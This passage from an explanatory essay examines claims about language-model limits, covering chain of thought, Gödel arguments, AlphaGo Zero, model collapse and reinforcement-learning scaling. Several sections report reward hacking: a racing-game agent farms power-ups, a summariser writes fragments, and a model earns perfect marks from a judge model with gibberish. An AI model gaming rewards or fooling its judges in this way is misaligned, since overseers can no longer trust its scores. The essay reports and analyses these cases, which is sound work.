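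Such circuits can do quite a lot, including multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. They seem unable to do tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and third | C B A D E |
| Swap the third and fifth | C B E D A |
| Swap the first and second | B C E D A |

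Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can give the final order for every list of swaps, however long the list. If they are right, every transformer has some list length beyond which it can't reliably answer in one pass.

A chain of thought removes this limit, because each token the model writes starts another pass through all the layers. If the model writes out the order after every swap, as in the table, each new line depends only on the line above and one instruction. A thousand swaps then take a thousand lines, each no harder than the first. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that how much this adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, they are enough for tasks like the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length,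 a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the model will avoid mistakes as it works. The models in Apple's study made mistakes on Tower of Hanoi even when they wrote out their steps. The limit on one pass explains why a model may fail when it has to answer immediately, but it gives no reason to expect the same failure from a model that can write as much as it needs.

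### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem about logic to argue that no computer can match the human mind. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent formal system S with enough arithmetic, there is a sentence G that S cannot prove but that is true if S is sound (proves only truths). Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be S or any other such system. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) objects that the mathematician knows only that G is true if S is sound. To accept G, the mathematician must have good reason to believe that S is sound. S can't prove its own soundness, and it is unclear that people can establish it without circularity. *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound"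 procedure to find the truth. But they might use a computational procedure that is sound without being able to know that it is, or one that sometimes makes mistakes, and an AI system could do the same.

### What a valid proof would need

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they assert:

| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level language | An example |
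|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer program can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel |
| Complexity | A program could produce it, but would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument that a mind must work out which of its beliefs are relevant to each new situation |
| Learnability | An efficient program is possible, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
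| Representation | No setting of a language model's weights can produce it | The comparison of language models with tables of word sequences |
| Category error | It isn't a computational process at all | Bender and Koller's claim that form alone cannot teach meaning |

The kind of limit determines what evidence could support the claim. Minsky and Papert proved a limit on representation, and adding one layer to the network removed it. A category error may not imply that a model will fail at any task. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments are about learnability, even when their authors use stronger language. LeCun, for instance, argues that human-level language needs a model of the world. A large enough network could represent one, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text.

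A proof that machines cannot learn to perform at human level would first need a mathematical definition of that performance. It would then have to show that this particular task is hard, not just that it belongs to a class containing hard tasks. It would also have to cover learning methods whose inductive bias suits the task, and account for the data and computing power that developers could actually use. Nobody has come close to providing the definition. Human behaviour has no agreed mathematical description, and without one a mathematician cannot reduce a known hard problem to the task of learning it.

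The proof would also have to be about the right goal, an objection Rapaport (2023) raises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith argue that general AI would require a software emulation of the human brain, and that this is impossible because mathematics cannot predict the behaviour of such complex systems. Rapaport answers that they rule out only known kinds of mathematical model. They would need to show that no other kind is possible, which they don't attempt. He also questions whether a perfect model is needed. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety to drive as well as they do.

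The same objection applies to the Ingenia theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues define success as behaving as people do. A program can prove theorems or write software without working the way people do or making human mistakes. Even a correct proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would therefore leave open whether they can learn to do people's work.

Guerzhoy adds a more speculative argument about evolution. If human minds are physical and arose by physical processes, then those processes produced human-level language on Earth without a designer. Someone who thinks no physical process could do this efficiently must conclude either that an astronomically unlikely event happened or that problems like SAT are easy after all. This counts against the claim that human-level intelligence is intractable to produce by any means. It is much weaker evidence about training neural networks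 on text, because evolution took billions of years and happened across a whole planet.

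## The claim that a model cannot surpass its training data

In pretraining, the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match what people wrote, including their mistakes. Many people conclude that a model can never do better than the people whose work it learned from. This follows only if the model learns from nothing else and faithfully reproduces what it has learned. The clearest tests of both assumptions come from programs that play board games.

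### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built AlphaGo. The researchers first trained a network to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the expert's move in new positions 57 per cent of the time. They then copied its weights into a second network, which played against earlier versions of itself. A win earned a reward of +1 and a loss −1, and the policy gradient made the moves from won games more likely. The second network beat the first in more than 80 per cent of their games. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

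The full AlphaGo program added a search that looks ahead from the current position. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. According to DeepMind, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Google estimated that a human player would have had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the program's Move 37 in the second game against Lee.

Human games still helped AlphaGo. In its search, the network trained to imitate human moves worked better than the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. A sceptic could therefore attribute much of AlphaGo's success to the human games.

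### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo's successor used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems that learn to copy it. AlphaGo Zero started as a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training then repeats these steps:

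1. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages these estimates for each move.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move and turns the counts into probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. The program uses them to pick its move.
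3. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules of Go determine the winner, which gives the result z, either 1 or −1.
4. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its values towards the results of the games.
5. The improved network guides the next searches, which makes them stronger too.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

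(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Suppose a position has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the network prefers A. The search finds that A loses some stones a few moves later, so most simulations go to B.

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Search's probability | Push on the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 300 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,200 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 100 | 0.06 | −0.14 |

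Next time, the network will be more likely to give B a high probability before searching, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training also raises the network's value for that position.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human data, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The same method reached a superhuman level in chess and shogi within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

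Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later favored previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

### Why the ceiling disappears

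A network that matched human play would choose Move 37 about once in 10,000 tries, because imitation training penalizes unusual moves even when they are good. In self-play, a move becomes more likely if it leads to wins. The rules determine who wins regardless of what experts think of the moves, so every game can supply information that is missing from the human record. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

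Self-play games are training data too, and the final network, used without search, was much weaker than the player whose games it had learned from. It was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. But the games improved along with the player, so they set no fixed limit on its strength. Go is an unusually favourable case, since a computer can play millions of games and score each one exactly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives language models a similar signal in mathematics and programming.

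### A chess model that beat its teachers

Even without a reward, imitation can sometimes produce a player better than the players it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks with 50 million weights on chess games from the website Lichess, written as text. The networks were given no board or rules and were trained only to predict the next character. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two played at about a 1500 level.

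The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose that a position has two plausible moves, and that each player independently picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. Among three players, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Larger groups do better:

| Players voting | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
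| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A network trained on these players' games learns to give the right move a probability of 0.6. If the program samples from these probabilities, it plays the right move 60 per cent of the time, like the players. But it can sample at a lower temperature, τ, by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, the right move's probability becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent. At τ = 0.1 it is 98 per cent, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the study, the program almost always plays the most popular move.

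Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't beat the best of its teachers when it samples faithfully from what it has learned (a temperature of τ = 1), assuming that every teacher is equally likely to supply each example. At low temperature, the improvement in chess came mainly from a few positions in each game, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different places, so the most popular move, which low temperature favors, is often sound.

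The method fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of players fall for a trap, a model at low temperature falls for it every time, which is worse than the average player. The method also needs varied data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes account for the difference between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger group's moves did vary less, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mostly near the start or end of a game. The improved models were still not strong players. The one trained on players rated up to 1000 would be expected to lose more games than it won against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. The researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a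 model can find solutions human experts cannot.

### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested other ways a model might outperform the sources it imitates. They invented fictional people and places, then generated text from simulated experts who each knew some of the facts about them and were wrong about the rest.

When 100 experts each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The right answer didn't need a majority, because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. In another test, the experts specialised, and the model could become nearly perfect even if each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This works even when all the non-specialists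 share the same misconception, because specialists write most of the text on their own subject.

In the hardest test, the model had to answer questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where the founder was born, and the model had to name the founder's birthplace. The model got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for simple shortcuts, and over 60 per cent when it wrote down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

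### The "average of the internet"

A popular slogan is that language models are "the average of the internet, edited for tone". Lin objects that this confuses the distribution a model has learned with a particular sample from it. The average throw of a die is 3.5, which no throw produces. A language model likewise learns how probable each continuation is, given the text so far. After three pages of a physics paper, the model gives high probability to the kind of sentence a physicist would write, no matter how many web pages other people have written.

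The claim does fit much of what chatbots write. Lin attributes chatbots' blandness mainly to product choices, such as low temperature, post-training that favours generic phrasing, and the same instructions for every user. Low temperature removes rare good ideas along with rare blunders, so a model that gave AlphaGo's Move 37 a probability of one in 10,000 would almost never play it.

To benefit from unlikely ideas, a system has to generate them and then pick out the good ones. AlphaGo did this with search, and language models have found new mathematics with the help of automatic checks. In art, a person can select the good ones. For one exhibition, Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with the image model DALL·E and showed about 20. Without such effort, results can become more alike. In one study that Lin cites, readers found individual stories more creative when a language model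 had helped the writers, but those stories also resembled one another more.

### Model collapse

As language models write more of the text online, later models will learn from it. Many people expect this to ruin the later models, an effect called model collapse. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024). The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. That model then generated a dataset of the same size, the next model trained on that, and so on. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model continued with sentences about architecture. After nine more rounds, the continuation was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

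Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare dialect, and each model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the previous model. Even if every model learns its data perfectly, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the next dataset contains nothing about the dialect. If that happens, later models cannot recover it, because each trains only on the previous model's output.

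The result depends heavily on discarding the original data. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each generation, performance declined only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two procedures using small language models trained on children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. With an image model, adding the output to the earlier data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses vanished from its pictures of faces.

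They also proved a version of the result for a simple linear model. Suppose each new dataset introduces a random error whose square averages 1. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds 1 to the model's average squared error. If the data accumulate, the newest dataset is 1/n of the total in generation n, so it shifts the model by 1/n of its error and adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If developers discard the old data but make the nth dataset n times as large as the first, generation n adds 1/n, and the total grows slowly without limit.

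| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic datasets | Add to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Synthetic data can do harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

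Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues think developers can easily prevent the most dramatic scenarios by keeping their real data, which they have no reason to delete, but consider the loss of rare material a serious risk.

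The largest experiment suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch did notably worse when used alone, and mixtures with a lot of it showed signs of collapse. A rephrased page still carries information from its human author, which may explain the difference. But Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results don't show what happens after many rounds.

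Papers from 2026 disagree about how harmful synthetic data is. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop generalising any better when as little as 0.1 per cent of its training data is synthetic, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers recovery from collapse nearly impossible. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that synthetic data strengthened the skills an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on school mathematics already had, but weakened those it was bad at. The paper recommends writing new data for the weak skills. This evidence is a reason to use synthetic text carefully, but it does not show that such text must ruin later models.

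### Learning without an outside check

AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games for 40 days and kept improving, while the language models in the Nature experiment got worse. AlphaGo Zero's search and the rules of Go separated good moves from bad ones, but in the language experiment whatever a model wrote went into the next dataset, whether or not it was true.

Some newer methods reward a language model for its own confidence, or for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Like majority voting, this can help when the model is usually right, but it reinforces any mistake the model makes most of the time. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback that relies less on independent evidence is more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports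 that models which revise their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that faulty reflection can reinforce their mistakes.

A model trained to imitate people can pool what many of them know and remove some of their errors, but to keep improving it needs a way to tell better outputs from worse ones, such as a search, an automatic check or an experiment. These methods vary greatly in the time and resources they require. A computer can score a finished game of Go almost instantly, whereas doctors may need years to find out whether a treatment works.

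## The claim that deep reinforcement learning only works in games

Many people conclude that deep reinforcement learning is good for games and little else, because few kinds of work are as easy to practise and score as Go. LeCun (2017) made this claim about reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, writing in the slides *A Path to AI* that it "doesn't really work in the real world".

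The best-known case for this view is Irpan's (2018) blog essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Whenever someone asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, said no, and estimated that this answer was right at least 70 per cent of the time.

### The evidence in 2018

Irpan's first complaint was that deep reinforcement learning needs too much practice. On a standard set of 57 Atari video games, with a separate network for each game, the best method of the time needed about 18 million frames per game to reach the median human level, or 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Most people learn these games in a few minutes. The previous best method needed 70 million frames, and the 2015 system that started this line of work did not reach that level in 200 million.

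Simpler methods often did better. A 2012 program controlled simulated robots in nearly real time without any training, by planning each movement in a physics simulator. Ordinary tree search outscored the 2015 system at Atari. Irpan admitted that these comparisons were unfair, because the planners could try out moves in a perfect copy of the game and the networks could not, but the unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants a working robot.

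Programs also learned to earn high rewards without doing the intended task. In a boat-racing game that gave points for collecting power-ups, the program kept collecting them instead of finishing the race. A robot arm that was supposed to lift a red block was rewarded according to the height of the block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over. Salesforce trained a model to maximise an automatic score for summaries, and the model with the best score wrote broken sentence fragments.

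Results also depended on luck. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random numbers, and three of the runs failed. Irpan would have looked for a bug if an image classifier had failed that often, but wrote that in deep reinforcement learning a 30 per cent failure rate "counts as working". The only practical uses Irpan could find were two Google projects, one to reduce data centres' power consumption and one to design neural networks automatically.

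Irpan still believed the method could work. The essay lists several ways the method might improve, including starting from a network that has already learned by imitation, as AlphaGo did, and reusing knowledge from earlier tasks. It ends by telling readers to ask again in a few years. People who cite the essay as proof that deep reinforcement learning cannot work outside games must also assume that the problems of 2018 are permanent, which Irpan rejected.

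### One number for a long attempt

Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts a 2016 talk in which LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. The bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, in which a system predicts parts of its data from other parts, as language models do in pretraining. Learning from human labels was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. LeCun's slides explain the proportions by the amount of information in each example. Predicting video frames gives millions of bits, though unreliable ones, while a label gives 10 to 10,000 and a reward occasionally gives a few.

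The same comparison is easy to make for text. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded gives on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that for most of pretraining, a language model gets about three bits from each token of ordinary text. A 500-word page is about 670 tokens, so it provides about 2,000 bits. A model working on a hard problem may write 10,000 tokens, or about 15 pages, before it learns whether its answer was right, whereas pretraining on that much text would have given it about 30,000 bits.

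When success is rare, even the one bit shrinks to almost nothing:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average information from one result | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99.998% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits | 0.0016% |

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Ord points out that most of the information in a hasty internet comment is its exact wording, which is of very little use, while knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful.

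The other difficulty is credit assignment, working out which actions deserve credit for the result. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to Patel in October 2025 as "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three get the right answer, training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the mistaken steps. Karpathy thinks a person would never learn like this, because people review a solution and decide which parts went well.

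Reinforcement learning works anyway because the noise averages out. Suppose a model checks its result in half of its attempts, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it checks and 20 per cent when it doesn't. The average is 40 per cent, so the tokens that begin a check get an average push of +0.2. An irrelevant remark gets +0.6 in an attempt that happens to succeed and −0.4 in one that fails, which averages zero. One attempt isn't enough to tell the two apart, but over 100 attempts the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.05 and the effect of checking stands out. Learning this way is wasteful but feasible if attempts take little time and compute. Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible" but said in the same answer that everything before it was much worse.

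### What pretraining changed

The Atari networks started with random weights, but a language model that started this way could not realistically learn mathematics from rewards. If it picked from 50,000 tokens at random, it would have about a one in 10¹⁴ chance of producing a particular sequence of three tokens, so it would almost never receive a reward.

A pretrained model starts reinforcement learning much further along than an untrained one. DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, got 15.6 per cent of answers right on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, before any reinforcement learning. On a problem with that success rate, 16 attempts include at least one correct answer 93 per cent of the time. Most of the information in the finished model can come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning only has to make the model more likely to do the better things it already does some of the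 time.

Mathematics and programming also turned out to have the features Irpan found in the successful game projects. A model can generate as many attempts as the developer can pay for, and an automatic check supplies a clear reward, so nobody has to simulate the world.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They skipped instruction tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each training step went as follows:

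1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A short template told it to write its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, plus a reward for using the right format.
3. The program compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question.
4. An update made the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. It limited how far any token's probability could move at once, and a small penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

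The comparison in the third step gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, ignoring the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. Older methods trained a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, to predict the reward as a basis for comparison. Comparing answers within the group avoids training that network.

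Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 of these steps, which produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human contestant, and to 86.7 per cent when it took a majority vote among 16 answers. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to check its work and try alternatives. It also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Accuracy jumped late in training, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

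No one showed the model worked solutions at this stage, but it had seen plenty in pretraining. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. (Whether such training adds abilities or only brings them out is a separate dispute.)

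R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it fully followed the instructions in only 46.6 per cent of prompts on a standard test. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 83.3 per cent after further rounds of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It improved little on its predecessor in software engineering because, according to Guo and colleagues, the tests took too long to run for large-scale training.

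Ord suspects that training of this kind produces deep but narrow skills, as it did with Atari, where learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found some support for this. They trained two models, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A good result in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how the same training will affect other tasks.

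### Returns on more compute

Irpan's runs often failed for no visible reason. Evidence from larger runs shows whether that instability was a permanent feature of the method.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time comparing training recipes, mostly on mathematics problems. In stable runs, the share of held-out problems that the model solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve as the compute, C, increased:

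R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With a starting score of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 60 per cent, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 hours, the score is 40 per cent after 10,000 hours, 50 per cent after 30,000 and 56 per cent after 90,000.

For their longest run, with a model of 8 billion weights, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Prediction was easier because the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training ones. Some of the other recipes they tried became unstable long before 100,000 hours, so instability was at least partly an engineering problem. The recipe also affected the ceiling, which rose from 52 to 61 per cent when the model's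 last layer used more precise arithmetic.

Meta reported a similar pattern for its Muse Spark model. The model's success on training problems rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps raised success by about the same amount. The company described the gains as "smooth, predictable" (Fortune, 2026). *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and settings also change predictably with compute. However, Cheng and colleagues tested how well both kinds of curve predicted performance later in training, and found that their reliability varied with the mix of training problems and the kind of task tested.

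In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that the gains from reinforcement learning, though predictable, require very large increases in compute. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model show that using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as such a small share of it. For R1-Zero, it used 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. Once they are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies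 total training compute by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before further increases became impractical.

The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord had estimated slopes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis. It also noted that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as the method DeepSeek had used, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI agreed with Ord that much of the benefit comes from longer chains of thought, which cost money every time somebody uses the model, but estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

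I would not read much into the exact figure of 10,000, which is the weakest part of Ord's case.

The point about the low starting base holds whatever the exact slope is. Both sides accept that reinforcement learning works in mathematics and programming, but they disagree about how many resources further progress there will take.

### Work that no program can check

A better objection is that most valuable work can't be scored against a known answer. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their training data because they couldn't mark them dependably, and they say it is hard to build a reliable reward for writing. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says coding has advanced so dramatically partly because a unit test either passes or fails, while writing is much harder to judge. His other reason is that coding is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put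 most of their people on it. Some of the gap between coding and other work may therefore be due to the companies' greater effort on coding.

The range of tasks that a computer can check also changes. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, as it did with AlphaProof's, and a program can check whether an agent booked a meeting by looking for the calendar entry. For other tasks, developers use substitutes such as reward models, language models acting as judges, and rubrics.

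A rubric splits a vague judgement into smaller ones. For a letter explaining a prescription to a patient, it might give three points for the correct dose, three for naming a dangerous interaction, two for saying when to call a doctor and one for plain language. A judge model checks each item and a program adds up the points. Four yes-or-no items can carry up to four bits of information instead of one, and a letter that gets only the dose right still earns three points. But a letter could score nine out of nine and still contain a false statement that no item covers.

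DeepSeek-R1's last round of reinforcement learning added a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety. The model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a similar test. Mathematics and coding scores changed much less. Part of these gains may reflect the model learning to write responses that language models rate highly, because language models grade both tests and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's own prompt format to produce the preferences its reward model learned from.

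Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them. Karpathy told Patel about an extreme case in which a model in training suddenly began to get perfect marks from a judge model, as if it had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had contained nothing like this, and the judge happened to rate it as certainly correct. Developers can add such cases to the training data, but the new judge will wrongly reward other outputs. Karpathy thought developers could train against a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

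That estimate was a rough one made in conversation, and DeepSeek's 400 steps already exceed it. But the underlying problem is well established. A model can learn to exploit a language model that judges its work, just as the boat in the racing game exploited the points system. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of the feedback separately from the ability of the model, because the reward can rise either when the model improves or when it fools the judge. Judges also cost money to run. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a choice between pass-or-fail rewards, which take little compute but carry little information, and learned judges, which can score the intermediate steps but use compute that could have gone into more attempts.

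So a narrower version of the objection still holds. Reinforcement learning can improve work that people or models can judge reasonably well, but nobody has shown that it can be scaled up as far there as in mathematics. It helps least where the quality of a decision becomes clear only after years, or where the judge has less expertise than the model.

### Robots

Robotics is the most direct test of whether deep reinforcement learning works in the real world. A robot cannot practise at the speed of a video game, and it can break when it falls. Researchers therefore train policies mostly in simulation, where attempts are fast and break nothing, but the simulation never quite matches the real world. Irpan already saw promise in one remedy, randomly varying the simulation's friction, lighting and object weights so that the policy can't rely on the details of any one version.

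In 2018 Irpan pointed out that Boston Dynamics, a well-known robotics company, did not use reinforcement learning. The company has since added reinforcement learning to the system that controls how its robot dog, Spot, walks. In 2023 a drone that researchers at the University of Zurich had trained largely in simulation beat champion human pilots in real races.

Walking and racing suit deep reinforcement learning for the same reasons that games do. Physics simulators model them fairly well, and falling over or missing a gate is easy to detect. Folding laundry or tidying a kitchen is harder to simulate and to score, since cloth is difficult to model and somebody has to decide what counts as tidy. Robot developers who use learned models to judge such tasks face the same choice as language model developers, between weak rewards that take few resources to produce and stronger ones that take more.

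## The claim that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models with many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests. With enough attempts, base models solved more problems than the same models after reinforcement learning.

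### Counting any success in k attempts

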